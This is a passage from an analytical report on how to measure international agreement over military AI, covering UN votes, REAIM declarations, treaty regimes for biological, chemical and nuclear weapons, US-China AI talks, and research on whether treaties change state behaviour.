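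States can also ask for a vote on a single paragraph, which helps show where they disagree. There were 11 such votes in the 2025 plenary. On the third operative paragraph, 138 states voted in favour, 5 voted against and 14 abstained, twice as many abstentions as on the whole text. According to the UN General Assembly record of the 2023 committee meeting, Russia's delegate announced votes against the draft and, separately, against two paragraphs of its preamble and two of its operative part.

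### Summit declarations

Instead of holding a vote, the host of each REAIM summit publishes a document, and governments tell the host whether they endorse it. Some governments endorse it after the summit ends, so the total depends on the date of the count.

The third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, ended on 5 February 2026. That day, 35 of the 85 states attending had endorsed its declaration, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Three weeks later, *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, put the number at 40. The undated list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 45 names. The number of endorsers has therefore risen from 41% to 53% of the number of states that attended.

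| Declaration | Endorsers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM 2023, The Hague | Over 50 | Yes | Yes |
| REAIM 2024, Seoul | Over 60 | Yes | No |
| REAIM 2026, A Coruña | 35, then 40, then 45 | No | No |
| US-led Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No |

The REAIM rows for 2023 and 2024 follow RSIS, which is probably right because it treats the two summits' declarations separately. Reuters reports that China joined neither declaration, but it covers both summits in one sentence and calls both documents a "blueprint for action", which was the title of only the 2024 Seoul document.

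Late endorsements also make summits harder to compare, because governments have had much longer to join the earlier lists. Timing alone does not explain the fall in 2026, however, since press reports counted about 60 endorsements at Seoul on the day.

The text partly explains the fall in endorsements. The 2026 document sets out 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and sharing information about national oversight. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. If so, the count fell partly because the document had improved, the opposite of what happens when UN sponsors dilute a text to keep their majority. RSIS found that the document still reflects only two of the five core recommendations of an expert commission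 set up through REAIM, and omits the commission's proposal for a permanent dialogue.

Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had also made countries hesitate to sign anything jointly. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want restrictions but fear limiting themselves when their adversaries would not.

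A country can be absent from Spain's list without being indifferent to the issue. Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand are absent, yet all three proposed negotiating a binding protocol in Geneva nine months later. They may think little of voluntary declarations. The absence of the United States, which had endorsed both earlier documents, is stronger evidence of a change of policy.

The Biden administration launched its own declaration, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, at the 2023 summit in The Hague and issued a revised version that November. Endorsing states agree, among other things, to review new weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding. All 58 endorsing states had joined by November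 2024, before the current US administration took office, so the total is not evidence that this administration will keep the commitments of the last one.

### What monitors count as support

Votes and endorsements are officially listed, but finding out what governments think about a question that hasn't been put to a vote requires reading their speeches. Automated Decision Research, the monitoring and research team that Stop Killer Robots set up in 2021, tracks states' individual and joint statements on autonomous weapons and records which states have taken which positions. It counts a joint statement as a statement by every state behind it.

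Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 76 states that have accepted the chair's draft as a basis for negotiations, 70 of them parties to the CCW. By the end of 2025, 46 states had done so through a joint statement that Brazil read out and a later working paper. Another 26 followed in March 2026, at a session where the African Group spoke for its members, and four more joined an updated Brazilian statement in September. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted 66 CCW parties in August.

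Group statements quickly raise the number of governments counted as having a stated position, including some that may have said nothing themselves. A member that didn't object to the group's wording counts the same as the country that drafted it.

| Total | What the states did |
|---|---|
| 130 states | Expressed general support for a legally binding instrument at some time since monitoring began |
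| 76 states, including 70 CCW parties | Accepted the draft elements as a basis for negotiating an instrument |
| Nearly 100 states | Backed negotiations on binding rules in November 2026 |

The first total is larger than the CCW's membership, so it must include states with no say in the convention's decisions. It is also cumulative, and such totals rarely fall because a government that loses interest usually stops talking about the issue without announcing a change of mind.

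Automated Decision Research notes that some of the 76 states have not explicitly supported a binding instrument, so the 76 are not a subset of the 130. Those states can still accept the draft because an "instrument" may turn out to be voluntary. Conversely, a state that wants a strong treaty may consider the draft too weak a starting point.

The third figure comes from the Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). It is almost 30 higher than the 70 parties counted two months earlier, in September. Some governments may have changed their positions in that time, but the two totals do not form a trend, because a state can be willing to negotiate without having accepted any particular draft.

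Automated Decision Research published its count on 4 September, based on statements about versions of the draft from May 2025 to 31 August 2026. The expert group adopted a weaker text the next day, so it would be wrong to cite the 76 as supporters of that text.

Stop Killer Robots wants a treaty, so it benefits when support looks broad. It is unlikely to have invented entries, because the monitor names the states and anyone can look up most of the speeches. Bias is more likely when someone decides whether a vague sentence counts as support, or which total goes in the headline. Human Rights Watch's figure of 70 parties is not an independent check, since the organization co-founded the campaign and probably used the same count. A better check would be for two people outside the campaign to code the same statements separately and publish their kappa, a measure of how closely they agree.

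The monitor also publishes figures that show weaker support for a binding instrument. At the March 2026 session, 26 countries spoke five times or more. Of these, 13 support a binding instrument, eight do not and five have not declared a position. Support among the most active delegations is therefore 50%, compared with 67% of all UN members on the count of 130. Russia and the United States were among the most frequent speakers, but in the overall total they are just two of the 63 members not counted as supporters.

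### Counting military spending instead of states

In a simple count Burundi matters as much as the United States. Weighting each state by its military budget gives an idea of how much armed force stands behind a position. If s_i is the military spending of state i, and x_i is 1 if the state voted yes or signed and 0 if it did not, the weighted share is

W = Σ s_i x_i / Σ s_i

SIPRI estimated world military spending in 2024 at $2,718 billion. The United States accounted for $997 billion of that, or 37%, China for about 12% and Russia for 5.5%.

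Take the plenary vote of December 2025. The six opponents made up about 44% of world spending, nearly all of it American and Russian. The seven abstainers (Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye) made up about 17%. That leaves 39% for the 164 states that voted yes, and the true share is slightly lower because 16 members did not vote. The same budgets applied to the 2024 plenary and to Spain's list of REAIM endorsers give the following:

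| Count | States | Share of UN members | Share of world military spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes votes, 2024 plenary | 166 | 86% | At most 70% |
| Yes votes, 2025 plenary | 164 | 85% | At most 39% |
| REAIM 2026 endorsers | 45 | 23% | About 27% |

The number of states in support barely changed between the two votes, but their share of spending may have fallen by around 30 percentage points. The American switch alone accounts for a drop of 37 points, partly offset by India, Ukraine and a few smaller states that no longer abstained. Weighting by spending also removes most of the UN vote's lead over the REAIM declaration, because Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Ukraine, Japan and South Korea are all on Spain's list.

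A total such as the 163 yes votes of 2026 cannot be weighted by military spending without a list of the countries that voted yes. Those countries' share of world military spending would differ by 37 percentage points depending on whether the United States was among them.

That sensitivity is also the method's main weakness, since a weighted index mostly tracks one government. Military spending is also a crude measure of who can build autonomous weapons, because it includes pensions, barracks and aircraft carriers, while the Zaporizhzhia drones ran on a cheap civilian computer. Ukraine accounts for only 2.4% of the world total but has far more experience of drone warfare than most of the countries that spend more. Weights based on drone production would suit the subject better, if armies published reliable figures.

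### How broad support could still matter

Supporters of a treaty object to weighting for a more basic reason: a rule that most states accept can come to constrain the rest, so the number of small countries behind it matters even if they own few weapons. This can happen through customary international law, which forms when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Customary law binds even states that never signed a treaty containing the rule, except, on the usual view, those that persistently objected while the rule was forming.

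International judges have treated General Assembly votes as possible evidence of such a belief. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice considered a long series of resolutions declaring the use of these weapons illegal, but concluded that they did not prove a rule, partly because many states had voted against or abstained. In its 1969 North Sea continental shelf judgment, the court had said that the practice behind a new custom should include that of states "whose interests are specially affected". For autonomous weapons, those would presumably include the countries that build and use them, so even the legal argument for counting every state gives some states more weight.

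Few states have voted against the resolutions on autonomous weapons, which helps the supporters' case, but the content of the resolutions is a larger obstacle than the opposing votes. The Assembly has asked for reports, consultations and further work in Geneva, but has not declared any use of these weapons illegal. Even a unanimous vote for such a text would be weak evidence that governments believe a rule binds them, though good evidence that they want the discussion to continue.

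A norm can also work through reputation, without becoming law, if governments come to see a weapon as shameful. A treaty among willing states would probably do more to create that stigma than another resolution. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, says the most committed states are increasingly prepared to pursue binding rules outside the CCW if it stays blocked. A government that ratified such a treaty would give up more than it has through any vote or endorsement so far, because it would accept legal limits on its own forces while Russia and the United States accepted none.

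## Talks on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and between the US and China

Biological and chemical weapons are already illegal, so the number of new prohibitions is not a useful indicator of progress on them. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, does the same for toxic chemicals and also bans their use. Both treaties define a weapon by its purpose, and the BWC covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it also bans a virus designed with AI for use as a weapon. States can still check compliance better and write the bans more fully into national law, and the treaties' institutions can respond faster to new science.

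### A biological ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has nearly 190 parties but no inspectors. Its support unit in Geneva employs about four people. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries hold vetoes. States negotiated an inspection protocol from 1995 to 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would fail to catch violators and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

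In December 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention. Its proposal most relevant to AI is a standing body that would review scientific developments, such as models that design proteins. On verification, the group has mostly discussed how states should keep studying the problem, so even an agreement would lead to more talks before any inspections. In December 2024 the group came close to agreeing on the science-review body and a companion mechanism for technical assistance, but it decides by consensus, and the session ended without a deal. The group also missed its target of finishing by the end of 2025. Its final deadline is the next review conference, due by the end of 2027.

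If the parties create a science body, its usefulness will depend mainly on the rules for its reports. A panel that can choose its own topics and publish its findings could warn about a new AI tool within months. If every government has to approve each sentence, the most reluctant one can weaken the warnings as much as it wants.

Analysts can also track how many BWC parties submit the agreed annual declarations on subjects such as high-containment laboratories and vaccine plants. A little over half do so. The count is a fair measure of administrative effort but not of compliance, since the Soviet Union filed declarations while running a secret weapons programme.

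The United States took up verification again on 23 September 2025, when President Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The speech included no design, budget or timetable. Such a system would presumably search satellite images, trade records, scientific papers and genetic sequences for signs of illegal work.

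Because illegal laboratories are rare, most of the software's alarms could be false. Suppose the world has 10,000 relevant laboratories, of which five are making weapons, and the software catches 90% of the illegal ones while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag four or five weapons laboratories and about 100 innocent ones, so only about one alarm in 23 would be genuine. Inspectors could check which alarms were genuine, but the BWC has no inspectors. The software could still be useful without them, because a government would have to spend more to hide a weapons programme from it. But it would not replace the inspections that the United States rejected in 2001.

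The proposal is only talk so far, although it is a surprising change of subject for Washington. A technical paper submitted in Geneva would be slightly better evidence that the US is serious. Opening American biodefence laboratories to a trial of the system would be much better evidence, because a government that wasn't serious would be unlikely to accept the scrutiny.

### Chemical inspectors and their lists

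The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague has about 500 staff. Before the pandemic it carried out roughly 240 inspections of industrial sites a year, and in July 2023 it confirmed the destruction of the last declared stockpile. AI threatens its routine inspections because they rely on lists of known weapons agents and their ingredients, which would not include a newly designed molecule.

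The parties can add chemicals to the lists, but slowly. Attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, and states did not agree to list that family of chemicals until November 2019. The drug-discovery model that Urbina and colleagues turned towards toxicity proposed thousands of candidates within hours. Additions to the lists will not keep pace with this, so their number is a poor indicator of how well the OPCW is adapting. Better indicators would be whether its laboratories can identify an unlisted agent, and whether its inspectors look for suspicious equipment and purchases as well as listed substances.

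So far the OPCW's work on AI has mostly produced advice. It held a global conference on AI in Morocco in October 2024 and ran a research challenge to find uses for AI in its own work. In 2025 its Scientific Advisory Board started a two-year temporary working group on AI. The group's final report will be useful mainly for any recommendations that require spending or change inspections, because states can be scored on whether they adopt them.

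Unlike parties to the BWC, OPCW members can decide by a two-thirds majority if they fail to reach consensus. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24, against Russian opposition, to let the organisation identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. An OPCW decision on AI would therefore show what most members want, and a failure to decide would be harder to blame on one government.

### Who decides to launch

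On nuclear weapons, governments have concentrated on keeping humans in control of the decision to launch. In a 2022 working paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting.

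The Lima statement includes China but covers less than the 2022 promise, in which the word "informing" extends human control to warning systems and the analysis leaders receive. The false alarm of 1983 began in a warning system, and Stanislav Petrov stopped it because he had the time and confidence to doubt it. Under the Lima wording, a president's decision would still count as human even if software had raised a false alarm and left five minutes to respond.

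A UN vote suggests almost the opposite about American policy. In November 2025 the General Assembly's First Committee approved a Mexican-led resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The resolution calls for human control of these systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons, and the United States and Russia were among those voting against it. In the committee, 69% of participating states voted in favour, compared with 92% for that autumn's resolution on autonomous weapons. The plenary adopted the resolution in December by a similar margin.

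The United States had already promised human control, so its vote is poor evidence that it wants machines to launch missiles. It probably objected to the link with disarmament, or to the General Assembly discussing nuclear command at all. An analyst who scored only the vote would conclude the opposite of the actual US policy. Russia's vote is harder to interpret because Russia had made no comparable public promise by then.

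Progress on AI is difficult to measure at the NPT review conference, which met again in New York in April and May 2026. The conference adopts its final document by consensus, and it failed to do so in 2015 over the Middle East and in 2022 over the war in Ukraine. When a conference fails for such reasons, the lack of an agreed sentence on AI is almost no evidence about states' positions on AI. A passage in a chair's draft shows what one diplomat thought might be acceptable, and a working paper shows its sponsors' views. Only an adopted document would jointly commit the treaty's five recognised nuclear powers, and it would still not cover India, Israel, Pakistan or North Korea.

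### Washington and Beijing, from September to Shenzhen

Direct talks between the United States and China involve only two governments, but these account for about half of the world's military spending. The talks also reveal positions that UN indicators miss. Bruun and colleagues report that in 2025 the United States rejected the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, arguing that centralised control would stifle innovation. A year later, the United States set up its own dialogue with China.

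According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism. Their officials had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, under the Biden administration. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, pointed out that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails during the new talks.

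Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, but that night the White House published a fact sheet announcing a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that some people had likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it. China published its own version the next day. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026) lists AI as the seventh of the eight items.

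EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told reporters afterwards that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he didn't describe any (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). China's account of the meeting had one line on the subject.

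| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | Established, with the next exchange "by November" | Agreed, with the next exchange "in November" |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed | Agreed, in almost the same words |
| Name of the technology (September) | Both sides will call it "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout |
| AI in general (Shenzhen) | "Joint guardrails" are needed | Coordinate, prevent security risks and keep AI "always under human control" |
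| Military decisions (Shenzhen) | Humans must always be involved, according to Bessent | Not mentioned |

The incident channel is the best supported of these items. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, and their sentences on the channel are nearly identical except for the name of the technology, which suggests that officials had negotiated the wording. The White House said both countries had agreed to say "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but China's list did not use it, which is a reason to be careful about relying on one side's account.

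The channel may also have little to do with weapons. Bessent described it as a way to warn about incidents involving AI models, a description that fits a runaway cyber attack better than a drone selecting the wrong target. The trade officials who created the dialogue do not command armed forces. Xinhua separately reports that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Rules on military AI would be more likely to appear in that memorandum.

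### The agreement Bessent reported

Bessent described the military agreement on CNBC on 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, quotes him as saying the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. He also said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved.

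A rule requiring human control over every military decision is much stricter than one covering only the start of major operations. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia chose its own target, so it would break the first rule. It would satisfy the second because soldiers launched it and one drone is hardly a major operation. David Petraeus believes a person approved the strike on the school in Minab, in which case it would satisfy both rules. Thorbecke calls the rule about major operations "the lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation between the US and China.

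The evidence for this agreement is Bessent's spoken account. The line on AI in China's readout, as Thorbecke quotes it, is about AI in general and does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin had another opportunity to put something in writing when they issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, report that the three leaders repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, with no date, but mention no commitment on AI.

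Likelihood ratios help weigh the interview against the apparent lack of a written text. The hypothesis is that both governments believe they made an agreement on military AI. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Bessent would report a real agreement, and a 60% chance that he would describe a merely friendly exchange as an agreement, since he was listing the trip's achievements. The ratio for his statement is then 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. Suppose also that governments write down 70% of real agreements of this kind, as they did in Lima, and 5% of friendly exchanges. The ratio for the missing text is then 0.3 / 0.95, or about 0.32.

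If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the combined ratio is 1.5 × 0.32, or about 0.5, which halves the odds that there was an agreement. The inputs are guesses, but the conclusion is fairly robust. With the other guesses unchanged, the ratio exceeds 1 only if governments leave more than about 63% of real agreements unwritten. Two leaders who distrust each other's lawyers might leave an understanding unwritten, but Lima is a recent counterexample.

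Even a real agreement might not amount to international coordination. Thorbecke argues that Beijing has its own reason to restrain autonomous machines, which could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. If so, China would keep humans in charge whatever the US did. Meanwhile, on the day of Bessent's interview, US diplomats in Geneva were resisting a legally binding protocol on autonomous weapons. The two US positions are consistent if the government prefers voluntary norms, but an analyst who records only the interview will overestimate what the US has accepted.

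### Acts that would confirm it

Talks between two powers avoid the problem in the CCW, where any of 128 parties can veto a decision. But they give analysts only a few sentences to score, often written for a domestic audience. The two governments' later actions are better evidence than a closer reading of those sentences.

| Later act | What it would add | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A text published by both governments | Shows that they accept the same words | "Human involvement" could remain undefined |
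| A named contact point | Shows that each side has assigned staff to the channel | The office might have no authority or technical knowledge |
| A first use of the channel | Shows that a government will share bad news with its rival | Either side may keep it secret |
| A second meeting of the dialogue | Shows that the talks have outlasted a summit | Officials can meet for years without deciding anything |

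A second meeting is the weakest of these indicators, since both governments had already promised one for November and holding a meeting requires little of them. It would be more convincing if the delegations included military officers as well as trade officials.

A published text would be more useful if it were detailed. The 1963 memorandum that created the hotline between Washington and Moscow specified the cable route and the equipment at each end. A 1988 agreement between the same two governments required each to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches and to identify the launch and impact areas. An equally detailed text on AI would define an incident and set a deadline for governments to report one. Outsiders could then tell when a government had failed to comply.

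The first use of a line would be the strongest confirmation, because a government that reports a dangerous failure of its own model gives its rival useful information. But setting up a line does not ensure that anyone answers it. The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a direct telephone link since 2008, yet China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

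Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Both governments could most easily confirm the agreement there by publishing the sentence Bessent said on television, with or without the word "major".

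## Whether agreements predict restraint

A published agreement between the United States and China on military AI would be useful evidence only if governments that make such promises then behave differently. Researchers have tested this for many kinds of treaty, though seldom for weapons treaties, and most of their findings are a reason for caution about counting signatures.

### The largest review of treaties

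The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, which Steven Hoffman and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. According to Hoffman's summary, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* (Democracy Without Borders), the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. Only 82 gave enough detail to pool. According to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, the analysis covered 53 treaties.

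Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. In the other five fields (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security), the team found no significant effect in the intended direction. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, add that enforcement, meaning penalties such as fines or expulsion from a treaty body, was the only design choice associated with better results in these five fields. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

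The finding on enforcement has a narrow base, as the counts in Down To Earth's *More harm than good* show:

| Field | Treaties | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 |
| Environment | 5 | 2 |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 |

Outside trade and finance, the evidence for enforcement therefore comes from two environmental treaties. Any weapons treaties are among the 28 in the last row, which also include at least five human rights conventions. None of the 28 had enforcement, so the data cannot show whether penalties make arms control work better. The data also exclude treaties between just two countries, including the nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow, and would exclude any deal between Trump and Xi.

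In a field with few studies, a finding of no significant effect is also weak evidence that a treaty failed. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many of these treaties either have not worked or have not been studied rigorously enough. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and air pollution, they converted each result to a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. More data shrinks the standard error, so the same effect produces a larger Z. Trade statistics are plentiful, which may partly explain why trade treaties score higher than others.

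Treaty effects were largest in studies that measured from signature, much smaller in those that measured from ratification, and absent in those that measured from entry into force. Hoffman concludes that treaties work mainly by socialising governments during the talks. But governments may also sign when they have already decided to change, in which case the treaty did not cause the decision.

### Compliance and depth

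Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) set out the classic version of this problem in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They accepted that states comply with most treaties and that punishment is rare, but rejected the inference that punishment is unnecessary.

Their analogy is a school board member who wants to cut music budgets. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras have lost most of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that has kept its funding. The orchestras in both districts make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals waste money. But her own orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Governments likewise choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect everybody to break, so high compliance may only mean that a treaty required little change.

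To compare compliance records fairly, an analyst has to know how difficult each treaty is. Downs and colleagues call this the depth of cooperation:

depth = conduct expected without the treaty − conduct the treaty allows

Nobody can observe what a state would have done without the treaty, so they suggest estimating it from the situation at signing or from the trend before it. The choice can change the treaty's estimated effect. If an army has 1,000 attack drones, expects to have 3,000 in five years and accepts a limit of 2,500, the treaty prevents 500 drones if the estimate uses the trend, but none if it uses the number at signing.

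Deeper treaties are also more tempting to break. In simplified form, a treaty of depth d holds if

g(d) ≤ b(d) × (δ + δ² + … + δ^T)

Here g(d) is what a country gains by cheating once, b(d) is what it gains in each period when everybody complies, T is how many periods the others stop cooperating after a violation, and δ is how much the country values the next period relative to the present one. As a treaty gets deeper, the gain from cheating rises faster than the benefit of compliance, so the punishment has to last longer. In the paper's example, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and δ is 0.95. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a tariff cut of 5%, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

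Some arms control agreements have required little restraint. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at the number the two countries already had or were building. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the size of warships, required much more restraint, and its parties cheated. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20%, and two American aircraft carriers came to nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000. The United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations and did little about the ones it suspected.

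The 1991 START treaty is harder to classify. It cut nuclear warheads by about 40% and had no formal penalties, so it looks like a deep treaty that worked without enforcement. Downs and colleagues doubted that it was so deep, because the baseline for judging its depth was Soviet behaviour, and the Soviet Union collapsed within months of signing.

### The case for managing compliance

The main targets of this criticism were Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, the leading figures of what Downs and colleagues call the managerial school. They attribute most violations to vague wording, a lack of money or skill, and changes that no government controls. In their view, sanctions are expensive, mostly available to powerful countries, and can set off rounds of retaliation. They recommend better dispute settlement, technical help and transparency. Transparency can deter cheating even without sanctions,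 because a country gains less from a violation that others will probably discover.

*On Compliance*, published in 1993 before the criticism appeared, contains their best answer on depth. It argues that governments work out their interests partly while negotiating. If so, what a state "would have done anyway" is not fixed, and a treaty that looks shallow when signed may already have had its effect during the negotiations. Hoffman's finding about signatures fits this account and the sceptical one equally well. Downs and colleagues concede that new technology, prices, ideas and domestic politics have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

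The managerial account attributes treaty violations to limited capacity or misunderstanding of the terms. Under weapons treaties, it explains missing reports much better than hidden arsenals. Many of the governments that skip their annual Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) declarations probably lack staff, but a government that builds a secret weapons plant is breaking the treaty deliberately.

### Who joins

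A treaty might constrain the states that join, or it might screen them, so that its members are mostly states that would have behaved well anyway. Later research has tried to separate these two effects. The best-known dispute concerns an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting ordinary foreign payments. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that governments that accepted the rule mostly kept to it. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that these governments had differed from the others before they accepted it, and that correcting for this removed most of the effect. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared similar countries that had and had not accepted the rule, and found the effect again. The two sides disagree largely about how to model motives that cannot be observed.

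Nuclear weapons raise the same difficulty. *State commitments and inhumane conventional weapons* cites earlier findings that an alliance with the United States or the Soviet Union made a country more likely to ratify the NPT, while involvement in military disputes made it less likely. Countries under a superpower's protection had less need for nuclear weapons, so the treaty alone does not explain their restraint. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016 by estimating each government's general willingness to join treaties. They still found that NPT members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is probably the best statistical evidence that a weapons treaty can work, though the NPT, unlike most weapons treaties, has inspectors.

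If a treaty only screens, meaning that it attracts states that would have shown restraint anyway, membership can still predict behaviour very well. But membership is a poor indicator of international coordination, because the members are not changing what they do in response to one another.

### Two biological weapons programmes

The history of biological weapons includes both kinds of error an indicator can make, within six years of each other.

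In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the American stockpile destroyed, which was done by 1973. No treaty required this. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned only the use of such weapons, and the United States had not yet ratified it. An analyst who looked only for a binding ban on possession would have missed this restraint.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was a founding member when it took effect in 1975. Around the same time, it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that hid a growing weapons programme. The wider effort eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that defectors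 exposed the programme, which the convention's procedures never detected. Throughout this period, a count of parties to the convention would have shown the Soviet Union and the United States as equally committed.

The two cases fit the argument about depth well. The United States complied with the convention, which required almost nothing more of it because it had already given up its weapons. The Soviet Union cheated rather than dismantle a programme it valued. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, neither government could have proved to the other that it was complying.

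Joining an unverified treaty is weak evidence that a government has no secret programme. Suppose 95% of governments without a secret programme would join, and so would 80% of governments with one. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2. If credible inspections deterred most governments with secret programmes, so that only 20% of them joined, the ratio would rise to 4.75.

### Landmines

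The 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines is the strongest case that a treaty can restrain countries outside it. The United States never joined, but it has not produced these mines since 1997 and, apart from a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002, has not used them since the Gulf War of 1991. Legal trade in the mines has also almost stopped, and a list of the treaty's members would show neither this nor the US restraint.

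It is less clear how much of this the convention caused. The US Congress banned exports of the mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the campaign against them was already changing American policy. The stigma also has limits. Russia, another non-party, has laid vast numbers of mines across Ukraine, and in 2024 the United States agreed to send mines to Ukraine.

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations, because the convention does not let a withdrawal take effect while the departing country is at war. The five departures reduced a membership of more than 160 countries by about 3%. But all five countries border Russia, and they left because they expected to need the mines. Their earlier compliance had shown only how they behaved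 when they had little reason to use them.

Finland joined the Mine Ban Treaty in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines, a costly signal that would have passed almost any test of sincerity. This was good evidence of what Finland wanted at the time, but it did not reliably predict what Finland would do after Russia invaded Ukraine.

### Inspecting software

Wasil and colleagues compared five security arrangements and concluded that verification is essential. Hoffman's team found no benefit from oversight or transparency. Both can be right, because inspections may let others see a government's conduct even when they fail to change it. A treaty is useful as an indicator when it makes conduct visible in this way. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, became less useful when Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February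 2023. Both governments said they would respect the limits, but neither could fully check the other. A list of treaties in force would not have reflected this change, because New START remained in force until February 2026.

Inspectors also miss violations. An exiled opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and defectors had earlier revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme. Any count of detected violations therefore depends partly on whether people with knowledge of them come forward.

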